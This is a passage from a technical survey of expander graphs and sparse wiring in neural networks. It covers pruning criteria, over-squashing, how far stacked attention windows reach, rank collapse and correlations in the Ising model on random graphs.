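They prove that if every layer is an expander with n units on each side, a number of layers proportional to log n connects every input to every output. The proof applies the earlier argument about growing balls, forwards from an input and backwards from an output, with a growth factor of at least 1 + γ per layer, where γ is the spectral gap divided by D. For 1,024 units and D = 32, even the best possible gap gives a growth factor of only 1.65, so the proof guarantees full connection after 26 layers, while the direct count above gives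 three.

A second theorem extends the expander mixing lemma from edges to paths. Over t layers, about Dᵗ|S||T|/n paths lead from a set S of inputs to a set T of outputs. (The paper prints D instead of Dᵗ, which is correct only for one layer.) In the example, two layers give an average of one path per input-output pair, and three layers give 32.

The main experiment compares X-Nets with grouped convolutions, which divide the channels into groups with no connections between groups. Prabhu and colleagues applied both patterns to the later layers of MobileNet-0.5, a small image classifier, and measured its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The unmodified model scored 63.39%.

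| Reduction in connections | Grouped | Expander |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 57.45 | 58.22 |
| 4 times | 49.41 | 54.00 |
| 8 times | 45.13 | 49.23 |
| 16 times | 39.03 | 44.63 |

The expander outperforms grouped layers at every level, but the comparison is extreme because stacking grouped layers splits that part of the network into pieces that never exchange information. The experiment therefore shows that disconnection hurts performance, but it doesn't test whether a large spectral gap is better than a small one when both networks are connected.

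With the same amount of computation, X-Nets outscored dense models by about one percentage point or less. A 101-layer ResNet with half its connections scored 74.87%, against 74.46% for a dense 50-layer ResNet. X-Nets were also nearly as accurate as networks pruned during or after training, but sometimes had more weights. On AlexNet, an older image model with 61 million weights, the better X-Net scored 56.2% with 9.7 million weights, while one pruning method scored 56.9% with 3.4 million.

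An X-Net is a randomly pruned network in which every output keeps the same number of inputs, but Prabhu and colleagues did not compare X-Nets with other randomly pruned networks. The random choice of connections made little difference to accuracy. Over ten runs on the CIFAR-10 images, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.18 points for an X-Net and 0.12 for the dense original.

Lutzeyer, Wu and Vazirgiannis (2021), in *Sparsifying the Update Step in Graph Neural Networks*, used the same random layers only to mix the coordinates of each node's own vector, while message passing still followed the input graph. With 10% of the connections in these layers, one standard model scored 66.33% instead of 66.50% at classifying enzymes, and 70.70% instead of 71.22% on the citation network ogbn-arxiv. However, removing the layers' linear maps altogether did no harm on six of the nine datasets, so no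 pattern of connections could have made much difference there.

### Designed patterns and fast hardware

In the example, connecting all 1,024 inputs to all 1,024 outputs takes at least two layers, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. Random wiring leaves about a third of the pairs unconnected at that depth because multiple paths from the same input can lead to the same output. RadiX-Nets, which Kepner and Robinett introduced in 2019, avoid these collisions by using arithmetic to choose the connections. Vooturi and colleagues describe the RadiX-Net pattern as cyclical diagonals.

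We can build a two-layer version for the example. In the first layer, output j reads inputs j, j + 1, and so on up to j + 31. In the second, output j reads first-layer outputs j, j + 32, j + 64, and so on up to j + 992. Positions wrap around at 1,024 in both layers. Every number from 0 to 1,023 is the sum of one first-layer offset and one second-layer offset in exactly one way, just as every two-digit number has one tens digit and one units digit, so exactly one path joins each input to each output. Repeating only the first layer's wiring would produce a sliding window, which needs 33 layers to cover the same distance.

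Scattered connections run slowly on graphics processors, as in BigBird. In 2017, Gray, Radford and Kingma published GPU programs that work with blocks of weights, and they used them for recurrent networks whose blocks form a small-world graph. A 2020 study by You and colleagues gives the small-world idea some support. It found that the performance of randomly generated sparse networks was associated with their clustering and average path length, according to *Understanding Sparse Neural Networks from their Topology via Multipartite Graph Representations* (Cunegatti, Farina and colleagues, 2023).

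Blocks lengthen the paths here too. If each neuron's 32 inputs come in four blocks of eight, the example has 128 blocks, and each block takes input from only four. Three layers can then connect a block to at most 64 blocks, so full connection takes at least four layers.

Vooturi and colleagues combine block structure with expansion by multiplying small graphs. They first make a sparse Ramanujan graph by repeated doubling. The program copies a small complete bipartite graph, then randomly either leaves each edge and its copy in place or swaps their endpoints. Each doubling halves the density but keeps every degree the same, so five doublings turn a complete graph with 32 nodes on each side into a graph with 1,024 nodes on each side and degree 32. If the result is not Ramanujan, the program tries again.

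To multiply two such graphs, the program replaces every 1 in the first graph's zero-one matrix with a copy of the second graph's matrix, and every 0 with a block of zeros. The design for GPUs multiplies four graphs, two of them sparse and two complete. The outer sparse graph lets the processor skip large blocks of zeros, and the inner one makes the remaining blocks sparse too. The complete graphs make groups of neurons read the same inputs, so the processor can load a value once and reuse it. The pattern also takes little memory. In one example, 22 stored edges are enough to reconstruct a graph with 512 edges.

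Vooturi and colleagues prove that the spectral gap of a product approaches the best possible gap as the graphs grow at a fixed density. At practical sizes, the gap can be much smaller than the best possible. If both factors have 32 nodes on each side and degree 8, the product has 1,024 nodes on each side and degree 64. Its second eigenvalue can be as large as 42.3, while that of a Ramanujan graph of the same degree is at most 15.9. The guaranteed gap is therefore 21.7 instead of 48.1.

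The smaller gap did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and the time for one forward pass in milliseconds. In all the sparse networks, 93.75% of the weights outside the first and last layers are set to zero from the start.

| Pattern | VGG19 accuracy | Time | WideResNet accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 70.64 | 22 | 77.20 | 40 |
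| Unstructured | 62.33 | 50 | 73.09 | 69 |
| Blocks of 4 × 4 | 62.90 | 14 | 71.86 | 26 |
| Ramanujan product | 62.79 | 6 | 72.44 | 14 |

The three sparse patterns scored within about a point of one another, and on VGG19 all three scored about eight points below the dense network. The product stayed within one point of the unstructured pattern at every sparsity level tested, and it ran faster. Unstructured sparsity was slower than the dense network even with only one weight in sixteen left, while the product ran about three to four times as fast as the dense network.

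### Judging pruned networks by their eigenvalues

The designs above fix the wiring in advance. Other researchers take a pruned network and use its eigenvalues to predict how well it will perform. Their motivation is Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, that a dense network contains small subnetworks that can match its accuracy when trained alone. In 2022 Pal and colleagues proposed that the layers of good subnetworks are Ramanujan graphs.

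Their measure, as Cunegatti and colleagues present it, is the difference of bound:

Δr = 2√(d − 1) − μ,

where d is the average degree of a layer's graph and μ is its largest nontrivial eigenvalue in absolute value. A positive result means that the layer meets the Ramanujan limit. Pruned layers usually have uneven degrees, so Hoang and colleagues proposed a version in 2023 that averages the difference over regular subgraphs of the layer. A third measure, also from Hoang and colleagues, averages the spectral gap of these subgraphs and takes the sizes of the weights into account.

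Kalra and colleagues extended the idea to recurrent networks and to LSTMs, a type of recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every time step, so it is equivalent to a deep network that repeats one bipartite graph. They prune the smallest weights in stages and check that the following quantity remains positive:

Δ_S = (2√(λ₁ − 1) − λ₂)/λ₂.

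Here, λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues of the layer's matrix of absolute weights. One of their tasks is to recognise handwritten digits from images presented one row of pixels at a time, and the others use CIFAR-10 images and recordings of spoken words. They report that accuracy stays high while the criterion is positive and drops sharply with further pruning, including when they add noise to the images.

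This evidence does not isolate the effect of expansion, because each round of pruning lowers both the density and the spectral criterion, and either could explain the loss of accuracy. A better test would compare networks with the same number of connections but different spectral gaps. The criterion also depends on the scale of the weights. If λ₁ is 10 and λ₂ is 7, the criterion is negative. Halving every weight reduces them to 5 and 3.5, which makes the criterion positive even though the wiring is unchanged.

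### The comparison with plain density

Cunegatti and colleagues tested whether the Ramanujan measures contain more information than density, the share of weights left in each layer. They trained 1,260 sparse networks, with three runs for each combination of seven pruning methods, four architectures, three image datasets and five levels of sparsity. Layer by layer, the difference of bound and its averaged version almost always had a correlation above 0.9 with density, and the weighted gap had a slightly lower one.

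This happens in random layers because the second eigenvalue is about 2√(d(1 − d/n)) for n units on each side and d random connections per unit, so the difference of bound depends only on the layer's size and density. With 1,024 units on each side, the difference is about 0 for 32 connections per unit, 0.9 for 102, 13 for 512, and 64 for a dense layer. Among random layers of the same size, a better score mostly means more connections.

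The measures also cannot be computed when units have fewer than three links, because a Ramanujan graph must have a degree of at least three. Units often have fewer than three links at high sparsity, where poor connectivity is most likely to cause trouble. For example, a typical early layer of ResNet-20 has 144 input nodes in this representation and 16 output channels, so it has 2,304 weights. Removing 98% of them leaves 46, or about one link for every three input nodes.

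Density was also about as good at ranking the pruning methods by the accuracy they would produce. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking, it scored 0.72 on the shallow network Conv-6 and 0.35 on a wide ResNet, better than all three Ramanujan measures. The weighted gap did better than density on ResNet-20 (0.45 against 0.35) and ResNet-32 (0.49 against 0.25), which is the best evidence in these results for a spectral measure. But the weighted gap uses the sizes of the weights as well as their positions, so these scores do not show that the wiring matters.

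Cunegatti and colleagues also measured the spectral gap of each whole network, with its layers joined into one graph. When they held the architecture fixed and varied sparsity, networks with larger gaps tended to lose less accuracy. When they held sparsity fixed, the correlation was low and had no clear pattern. We would expect this if density, rather than expansion, explained most of the relationship.

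Simpler properties were more informative in very sparse networks. These included the number of units with no incoming or no outgoing connections, and the number of connections that lead only to or from such units. At fixed sparsity, 16 measures on the joined graph together explained 50% to 59% of the variation in accuracy loss. Measures taken on each layer separately, in the encoding used by Pal and Hoang, explained 2% to 28%. Connections between layers therefore affect accuracy, but no single measure, including the spectral gap, predicted it well in every setting. All the networks were convolutional, so the result may not extend to transformers.

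### Random pruning as a baseline

If the eigenvalues of random layers give little information beyond density, the obvious baseline for expander wiring is ordinary random pruning. The same experiments compare it with four methods that choose connections by estimated importance before training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 95% of the weights removed.

| Method | Conv-6 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | Wide ResNet |
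|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 68.5 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 74.2 |
| SNIP | 56.7 | 41.9 | 46.4 | 63.3 |
| GraSP | 59.6 | 45.9 | 52.8 | 64.2 |
| SynFlow | 60.5 | 38.2 | 44.0 | 60.5 |
| ProsPR | 59.6 | 31.7 | 35.2 | 61.5 |
| Random, same density in every layer | 54.8 | 39.1 | 46.1 | 62.7 |
| Random, ER | 55.6 | 47.2 | 53.6 | 64.1 |
| Random, ERK | 56.0 | 47.2 | 53.0 | 64.7 |

ER and ERK place connections at random but keep a larger fraction of the possible connections in small layers. Under ER, this fraction is proportional to (n + m)/(nm), where n and m are the numbers of units on the layer's two sides. When n and m are equal, each unit therefore keeps about the same number of connections regardless of the layer's width. ERK's formula also includes the window size in convolutional layers.

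One of these two random methods has the highest score in three of the four columns. The importance-based methods are clearly better only on Conv-6. On ResNet-20, distributing the same total number of random connections differently across layers raises the score by eight points, more than any difference between the patterns in the Ramanujan product experiment. Lutzeyer and colleagues cite Frankle and colleagues, who similarly found that methods for pruning before training do no better than choosing how many weights to remove from each layer. A claim that expander wiring helps therefore needs a random baseline with the same number of connections in each layer as the expander network.

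Importance-based pruning can still speed up early training. *The Graphon Limit Hypothesis* (2025) examines the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a training step on one example changes the output for another. These are not the eigenvalues of the wiring. Under SNIP and SynFlow, the kernel became more concentrated in a few directions as sparsity rose, while random pruning kept the spectrum broad at every sparsity tested. Training loss also fell faster under SNIP and SynFlow than under random pruning in the first 200 steps. The table above suggests that a faster start does not reliably lead to a better final network.

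### Recent work on sparse training

A fixed pattern can be a disadvantage even when it is well connected. Dynamic sparse training starts with a sparse network, then repeatedly removes some connections and adds others. *Heterogeneous Connectivity in Sparse Networks* (2026) cites results in which fixed connections were less accurate than dynamic ones by about 1% on handwritten digits, 1.4% to 1.7% on CIFAR-10 and 4.3% to 7.0% on ImageNet. In its own experiments with fixed connections, varying the number of inputs from neuron to neuron made no difference to accuracy. At 90% sparsity, each neuron still had about 78 random inputs, which was probably enough to represent the simple data in these experiments. According to the paper, the result may not hold when a network has little capacity for its task.

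Cannistraci-Hebb training is a form of dynamic sparse training based on theories of how brain networks grow. It chooses new connections from the existing wiring alone, without using gradients. *Cannistraci-Hebb Training on Ultra-Sparse Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes the rule as favouring pairs of units whose shared local community has few links to the outside. This seems to make the network less like an expander.

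The same paper repeats an earlier claim that the method beat fully connected networks on several tasks with 1% of the connections. It also notes that training reduced some networks to about 30% of their original units. If both sides of a layer shrink that much, only 9% of the original pairs remain possible, and 1% of the original connections gives a density of about 11%. The remaining network is smaller and fairly well connected, so the 1% figure overstates its sparsity.

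The claim for language models is more modest. *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs* (2025) introduces a version that chooses connections partly at random, because the wiring is an unreliable guide early in training. It reports that networks with 30% of the connections model language as well as dense networks, or better. At that density, each unit in a layer of 1,024 has about 307 connections, and two randomly wired layers in a row would connect practically every input to every output. The comparison therefore concerns which connections to keep, since short paths are available either way. *EGGS-PTP* (2025) also applies expander patterns to language models, using them to guide structured pruning after training.

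*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses expansion for a different purpose, interpretability. A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the paper's version, the connections between features and activation coordinates form an expander, which saves parameters. In this kind of expander, any small set of features connects to almost as many different coordinates as it would if no two features shared a coordinate. This makes it easier to work out from the activations which features are present. Verifying this property for a given graph is NP-hard, but a suitably sized random graph has it with high probability.

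In such a dictionary, features can be close in hops but have little in common. Suppose each feature connects to 32 random coordinates out of 1,024. About 64% of feature pairs share at least one coordinate and are therefore two hops apart. But two features share an average of only one of their 32 coordinates, and features that all lie within two hops of one another may still be easy to tell apart.

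## How influence changes with the number of hops

Hop distance determines which units a signal can reach within a given number of layers. The size of the signal's effect on each unit depends on the paths leading to that unit, and summing over those paths gives an upper bound on the effect.

### Adding up paths

Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, analyse graph networks with layers of the form

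h_v^(t+1) = σ(c_r W_r h_v^(t) + c_a W_a Σ_u A_vu h_u^(t)).

Here h_v^(t) is the vector at node v after t layers, A_vu is the fixed weight on the edge from u to v, W_r and W_a are learned matrices, and σ is a nonlinear function. The constants c_r and c_a weight the node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors in the sum.

Suppose first that each node holds a single number. Let S = c_r I + c_a A, where I is the identity matrix, and let k be the steepest slope of σ multiplied by the largest learned weight. By the chain rule, the sensitivity of v to an input u after t + 1 layers is at most k Σ_z S_vz times the sensitivity of z to u after t layers. Applying this to every layer in turn gives

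|∂h_v^(L)/∂h_u^(0)| ≤ kᴸ (Sᴸ)_vu.

For vectors with p coordinates, kp replaces k. The entry (Sᴸ)_vu is the sum of the weights of all L-step routes from u to v, where a route's weight is the product of the entries of S along it and staying at a node counts as a step. If u is more than L hops from v, no such route exists, so the derivative is exactly zero.

In attention, the weights depend on the text, so the theorem does not apply directly, but a similar bound holds. A small change to token j alters j's value and its score at position i, and the derivative of the softmax makes both effects proportional to the attention weight of i on j. A change to i's own vector also alters its query, and we count this effect as a route that stays at i. As long as the vectors remain bounded, we can replace Sᴸ with the product of the layers' attention matrices, after adding the identity to each.

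The constant often makes the bound useless for units within L hops. If it is 2 per layer, 32 layers multiply the path weight by more than four billion, so a path weight of one in a million still gives a bound above 4,000, which rules out very little. Units more than L hops away have no influence, whatever the constant is.

### Over-squashing

Alon and Yahav described the over-squashing of distant information in 2021, and Topping and colleagues restated it in 2022 as a small derivative of one node's output with respect to a distant node's input. For nodes u and v that are r hops apart in a network with r layers, they showed that the derivative of v's output with respect to u's input is at most a constant times (Aʳ)_vu. In a tree where every node averages over 8 neighbours, only one path joins two nodes seven hops apart, so (A⁷)_vu is 8⁻⁷, or about one in two million.

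Nodes at the same distance can have very different path weights. Di Giovanni and colleagues calculated them for three test graphs.

| Graph | Path weight at distance r | At 10 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Ring with added crossing edges | (2/3)^(r−1) | 1 in 38 |
| Ring | (1/2)^(r−1) | 1 in 512 |
| Fully connected group attached to a path | 2^−(r−2)/(r√(r−2)) | about 1 in 7,200 |

They then trained four types of graph network to carry a label from one node to another, with as many layers as hops between the two nodes. The path with the attached group was consistently the hardest graph and the ring with crossing edges the easiest, as expected from the path weights.

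Wider vectors let the networks carry the label further, but they also raise the bound for every pair of nodes, near or far. Extra layers add longer routes but generally do not solve the problem, because the gradients needed for training vanish if each layer shrinks the signal. An intermediate number of layers may help, though Di Giovanni and colleagues conjecture that beyond some distance no number of layers is enough.

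They also compare how strongly a node responds to its own earlier vectors with how strongly it responds to those of another node, and add up the difference over all layers. If all paths are equally likely to be active, and under some conditions on the weights, this total lies between two multiples of the effective resistance between the nodes. The effective resistance is the voltage between the two nodes when every edge is a one-ohm resistor and one ampere flows from one node to the other. Each additional parallel route lowers this resistance.

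On a ring of 20 nodes, the resistance is 0.95 ohms between neighbours and 5 ohms between opposite nodes. On an 8-regular expander with a million nodes, it averages 0.25 ohms between neighbours and is about 0.29 ohms between distant nodes, if we treat each node's surroundings as a tree. By this measure, distant nodes in an expander are almost as accessible as neighbours, which helps explain why expander edges reduce over-squashing.

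### Averaging over a window and over an expander

If positions simply average their inputs, as in the definition of minimax fidelity, the path weights give each source's exact share of the result.

With a window of width w, half on each side, one layer moves the source of the signal by a random distance with a standard deviation of w/√12. Variances add over layers, so after twelve layers the standard deviation is w, although the stacked windows reach 6w on each side. For w = 100, the reach is 600 positions each way, but about 95% of the weight comes from within 200 positions and less than 0.3% from beyond 300. In a text of a million positions, the standard deviation would reach a quarter of the text's length after 75 million layers.

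Now suppose each position has d = 100 links in an expander whose nontrivial eigenvalues are at most λ = 20 in absolute value. *Diffuser* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard theorem about random walks on such graphs. It states that after t layers, the differences between the actual weights and equal weights add up to at most √n(λ/d)ᵗ. For a text of a million positions, this bound is 1,000 × 0.2ᵗ, which falls below 0.003 after eight layers. So with the same number of links and fewer layers, every position gets almost exactly a millionth of its value from each position in the text. The number of layers needed grows only with log n.

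### How far stacked windows reach

*Sliding-window attention* is usually said to reach as far as the number of layers times the window width, as in *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026). Guangxuan Xiao argued in 2025 that the effective reach is much shorter. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* summarises his conclusion as a reach proportional to the window width W, regardless of depth. One part of his argument concerns dilution, and the other concerns the residual stream.

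Ericsson (2025), in *what i've been reading*, explains how repeated averaging dilutes a signal. If each position averages over itself and the W − 1 positions before it, one layer moves the source back by a random distance between 0 and W − 1. Over L layers, the standard deviation of the total distance grows as 0.29W√L, which is taken as the effective range. But the standard deviation measures how widely dilution spreads the sources, not how far back they are. Because a causal window only moves sources backwards, their average distance is L(W − 1)/2, which grows in proportion to depth. With 12 layers and W = 100, the signal comes from an average of 594 positions back, with a standard deviation of about 100. The square-root rule does describe the distance for a window that looks both ways, because moves in opposite directions cancel.

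The second part gives a weight α to a position's own vector and 1 − α to the window average at each layer. *LT2* (2026) takes α to be between 0.9 and 0.99 in trained models. Each attention hop multiplies the signal by 1 − α. By this argument, with α = 0.95, influence falls below 1% at a distance of about 1.5 windows, regardless of the number of layers.

This calculation leaves out the number of ways to choose the layers where the hops occur. In the same model, a signal makes (1 − α)L attention hops on average and travels about (1 − α)LW/2 positions. With α = 0.95, that is 0.3 windows after 12 layers and 2.5 windows after 100. Depth therefore extends the range, but the average distance after 100 layers is only a fortieth of the nominal reach.

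Measurements on convolutional networks show a similar gap. In 2016 Luo and colleagues studied the effective receptive field, the part of an image that noticeably influences one output unit. They found that it is roughly Gaussian and fills only a small fraction of the theoretical receptive field, according to *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026). Plain averaging would produce the same shape. Fifty layers of 3 × 3 averaging cover a square 101 pixels wide, but the standard deviation of the influence in each direction is under six pixels.

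Trained attention can do better than plain averaging. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested this with five language models. They hid a secret code in filler text, let each model keep only the keys and values of the latest 512 positions, and asked it to choose the code from four options. Once the code's keys and values had left the cache, any information about it had to come through later tokens, which takes at least two hops.

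Immediately after that point, Muse Glimmer chose correctly in 100% of trials, Mistral 7B in 97%, Llama 3.1 8B in 82%, and two Qwen models in 47% and 32%. Random guessing would be correct in 25%. The number of hops was the same for all five models, so it cannot explain the differences. Mistral and Glimmer both have sliding-window layers in their original designs, which may help, but the models differ in many other ways.

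In a harder test, an early instruction specified which marker would come before the code. At least 512 filler tokens separated the instruction from the marker, and the code was 32 to 256 positions outside the final window. Glimmer averaged 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three were close to chance. The code was within about 1.5 windows of the end, so the experiment does not show that models can pass information through many successive windows.

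### Paths through residual layers

In a network with residual connections, a signal can pass through each layer's function or skip it, so L layers give 2ᴸ paths. Veit et al. (2016) argued that such networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, because the longer paths carry little gradient. Shi (2024) suggests in *TransNeXt* that stacking layers may therefore be a less effective way to exchange information in vision transformers than their designers expect.

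A simple model shows why the effective paths are short. Suppose passing through a layer's function multiplies the gradient by g, while skipping it leaves the gradient unchanged. In a network with L layers, the number of paths that pass through exactly k functions is C(L, k), the number of ways to choose k layers out of L. Together, these paths contribute C(L, k)gᵏ. The average path length, weighted by contribution, is Lg/(1 + g). With 50 layers and g = 0.25, this is 10 functions, compared with 25 if all paths count equally.

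Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, adds up the paths between positions in a trained transformer for a particular text. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, then multiplies the results across layers. In the final matrix, the entry for positions i and j estimates how much of i's final vector comes from token j.

The assumed equal split between attention and the residual stream strongly affects the result. Over 12 layers, it implies an average of six attention hops, whereas a residual weight of α = 0.95 implies 0.6. Rollout also ignores the MLPs and the size of the value vectors. Language models often put heavy attention on the first few tokens regardless of their content. If those tokens have value vectors close to zero, rollout still assigns them a large contribution.

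### Several hops in one layer

Diffuser, a sparse transformer for long texts, follows paths of several hops within a single layer. It first computes ordinary attention weights A on a graph of window, random and global links. It then starts with the value vectors, Z₀ = V, and repeats

Z_(k+1) = (1 − α)AZ_k + αV.

This α is a setting of the model, separate from the residual weight above. Each repetition moves information one more hop without computing new attention scores. Feng and colleagues use α = 0.1 and five repetitions, so the maximum number of hops is five times the number of layers. Expanding the formula with these values shows that walks of exactly five steps receive 59% of the weight and direct links only 9%.

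On Long Range Arena, a set of five tasks with long inputs, Diffuser had an average accuracy of 57.31%.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 57.31 |
| Without random links | 55.74 |
| Without global tokens | 55.19 |
| Without window links | 52.65 |
| Without diffusion | 52.36 |

Removing diffusion reduced performance the most, but the model's sparse pattern was designed to work with diffusion. Adding diffusion to existing models had a smaller effect, raising average text classification scores from 80.14 to 80.84 for BigBird and from 80.86 to 81.24 for Longformer.

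BigBird's experiments left open whether random links still help a model that already has a window and global tokens. In the second row of the table, random links added about 1.6 points to such a model. But the version without them also had fewer links in total, and diffusion uses indirect routes more than BigBird's attention does.

### When every position becomes the same

If every position gives equal weight to the whole text, every position computes the same average, so the rapid mixing of an expander also erases the differences between positions. Repeated attention has a similar effect called rank collapse, in which the vectors at all positions converge to one vector. In 2021 Dong and colleagues proved that this happens in networks made only of full attention layers. According to *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026), Noci and colleagues showed that rank collapse also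 stops the query weights from learning, because the attention pattern becomes uniform and changing those weights no longer affects it.

Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, extended the result to sparse masks. It requires at least one token that can reach every other, directly or through intermediate tokens. Let r be the radius, the largest distance from the best-placed such token to any other token, and let ε be a lower bound on the attention weight of every allowed link. After t layers, the difference between positions is at most

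C(1 − εʳ)^(t/r),

where C is a constant. For a given ε, a larger radius allows more of the difference to remain. In a text of 128 tokens, the radius is 1 under full attention and 64 if each token attends only to itself and its two neighbours.

A looser upper bound does not prove that the collapse is slower. For example, full attention with equal weights on all 128 tokens removes every difference in one layer, while the bound guarantees only a reduction of 1/128. Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence from experiments with BERT-based models on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens. With attention layers alone, the positions converged under all four masks tested, but more slowly under the more local ones.

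A mask with a smaller diameter needs fewer layers to connect all positions, but it makes their vectors more prone to collapse, meaning that they converge. Other parts of a transformer can prevent this. Adding layer normalisation, which in this analysis rescales each vector to a fixed length, stopped the collapse in randomly initialised models. This protection depends on the weights. The vectors can still converge if the value matrices only rotate or reflect them, while other value matrices keep them distinct. Complete pretrained models kept their positions distinct.

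### Many small influences

Hop distance gives only an upper bound on influence. A short distance does not guarantee any influence, as the string example showed, and contributions from paths of opposite sign can cancel.

Distant nodes can also have a large combined influence, even when each contributes little. When each unit averages its inputs, the shares from all sources add up to one, so the average share in a ball of B nodes is at most 1/B. On an expander, individual influence therefore becomes small as the ball grows, but the number of sources grows just as fast. In an 8-regular Ramanujan graph with a million nodes, the weights differ from equal weights by a total of at most 1% by 28 layers. Using the rough ball sizes given earlier, about 98% of a unit's value then comes from nodes more than five hops away, each contributing about a millionth. By contrast, with twelve layers of window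 averaging, ignoring everything beyond three window widths loses less than 0.3% of the weight.

The combined influence of those distant nodes depends on whether their values vary together. If a million values vary independently and by similar amounts, their average varies only a thousandth as much as any one of them, but if they rise and fall together, the average varies as much as each one does.

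## When correlations fade with hop distance and when they do not

Whether many distant values vary together depends on how strongly neighbours affect each other as well as on the wiring. The Ising model, originally a model of magnets, is simple enough to show both effects. Each node i of a graph holds a value x_i of +1 or −1, and the probability of a complete set of values is proportional to

exp(β Σ_edges x_i x_j).

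Each edge adds 1 to the sum if its ends match and subtracts 1 if they differ. The coupling strength is β ≥ 0. At β = 0 all configurations are equally likely, and a larger β gives more weight to configurations in which neighbours match.

Two nodes joined by a single edge match with probability (1 + t)/2, where t = tanh β = (e^β − e^−β)/(e^β + e^−β). Their correlation, the average of x_i x_j, is t.

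### Decay against branching

On a tree, we can generate the values by tossing a fair coin for one node and then moving outwards. Each new node copies the neighbour it was reached from with probability (1 + t)/2 and takes the opposite value otherwise. Each hop multiplies the correlation by t, so two nodes r hops apart have correlation tʳ, which falls exponentially with r for any t below 1.

Meanwhile, the number of nodes at each distance grows. In a tree where every node has d neighbours, d(d − 1)^(r−1) nodes lie r hops from a given node, and its correlations with all of them add up to

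d(d − 1)^(r−1) tʳ = (d/(d − 1)) · ((d − 1)t)ʳ.

The sum shrinks with distance if (d − 1)t is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

For d = 3, the threshold is t = 0.5. In a random 3-regular graph with a million nodes, two nodes are typically about log₂ 1,000,000, or 20, hops apart. At t = 0.4, two nodes at that distance have a correlation of about 10⁻⁸, and the tree formula gives a sum of about 0.02 over all nodes that far from a given node. At t = 0.6, the correlation of one pair is only 0.00004, but the sum is about 57.

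Below the threshold, hop distance can support a locality assumption even on an expander. At t = 0.4, a ball of radius 10 contains 0.3% of the million nodes but accounts for 89% of a node's total correlation with the others. This share depends heavily on the coupling, and falls to 18% at t = 0.49.

Above the threshold, the tree formula fails because a finite graph has many longer paths between the same two nodes. Roughly, if the 3 × 2^(r−1) paths of length r from a node are spread evenly over the million nodes, then at t = 0.6 they add 1.5 × 1.2ʳ/1,000,000 to the correlation of each pair. Longer paths therefore add more than shorter ones, and paths of 74 steps alone would add more than 1, the maximum possible correlation. *Polynomial mixing of the critical Ising model on sparse Erdos-Renyi graphs* (2025) uses a construction by Weitz that handles such paths exactly by unfolding the graph into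 a tree of walks that never revisit a node.

### One shared majority

Above the threshold, the values on a random regular graph almost always have a clear majority of +1 or −1. Their average, called the magnetisation, is close to m or −m with equal probability, and physicists call these two cases phases.

A recursion in Gerschenfeld and Montanari (2007), in *Reconstruction for models on random graphs*, gives the size of m. Take a tree whose outermost values are all +1, and work inwards. If h is the average value of a node when we include only its outward branches, the average at the next node inwards is

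f(h) = [(1 + th)^(d−1) − (1 − th)^(d−1)] / [(1 + th)^(d−1) + (1 − th)^(d−1)].

For small h, this is about (d − 1)t·h. Below the threshold, repeating the step brings h down to zero, so even the most extreme boundary condition has no effect far away. Above the threshold, h settles at a positive value. The condition (d − 1)t = 1 is also called the uniqueness threshold, because up to that point the infinite tree has only one possible equilibrium distribution.

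For d = 3 and t = 0.6, h settles at 0.745. Combining all three branches of a node gives m = 0.894, so about 95% of the nodes hold the majority value. The same calculation gives the correlations in the last two columns below.

| Hops | t = 0.4 | t = 0.6, tree formula | t = 0.6, random graph | t = 0.6, random graph, given the phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.867 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.801 | 0.004 |
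| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.800 | 0.00002 |
| 20 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.00004 | 0.800 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

On the random graph, the correlation levels off at m², or 0.8, because distant nodes usually both hold the majority value. It is hardly lower at 20 hops than at one. Once the phase (the sign of the magnetisation) is known, the correlation falls by a factor of three with each hop while the number of nodes at that distance only doubles, so distant nodes are nearly independent. The phase is then the only information about one region that helps predict a distant one.

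Montanari, Mossel and Sly (2009) proved in *The weak limit of Ising models on locally tree-like graphs* that this picture is correct for large regular graphs that look like trees around almost every node. They need expansion to show that fixing the overall majority leaves a single phase. In an expander, many edges would join a large region of +1 to a large region of −1, and at t = 0.6 each mismatched edge makes a configuration four times less likely.

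Their counterexample is a graph made of many pieces, either separate or joined in a ring by a few edges. Each piece can have its own majority, so the overall majority is weak evidence about any one piece. *Ferromagnetic Ising Measures on Large Locally Tree-Like Graphs* (2012) extends the result for expanders to graphs with unequal degrees.

The two phases also last longer than ordinary fluctuations. Glauber dynamics repeatedly picks a node and redraws its value according to its neighbours' values. Above the threshold, this process takes time exponential in n to move between the phases, but it can settle quickly within one of them. Li and Sly (2026), in *Improved rapid phase ordering for Ising dynamics on random regular graphs*, prove that if the process starts with a large enough surplus of +1 values, it reaches equilibrium within the plus phase in time proportional to log n. Their proof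 requires a large degree d and a coupling of at least a large constant divided by d. Paliy and Sohn (2026), in *Rapid mixing within a phase for Ising models*, also prove fast settling at couplings of order 1/d, where earlier work needed order (log d)/d.

### What typical distant values reveal

The uniqueness threshold concerns an extreme boundary, with every distant value set to +1, while the reconstruction problem concerns typical distant values. Suppose the copying procedure generates values on a tree, and we see only those at distance r. Reconstruction is possible if we can still guess the starting value better than chance however large r becomes.

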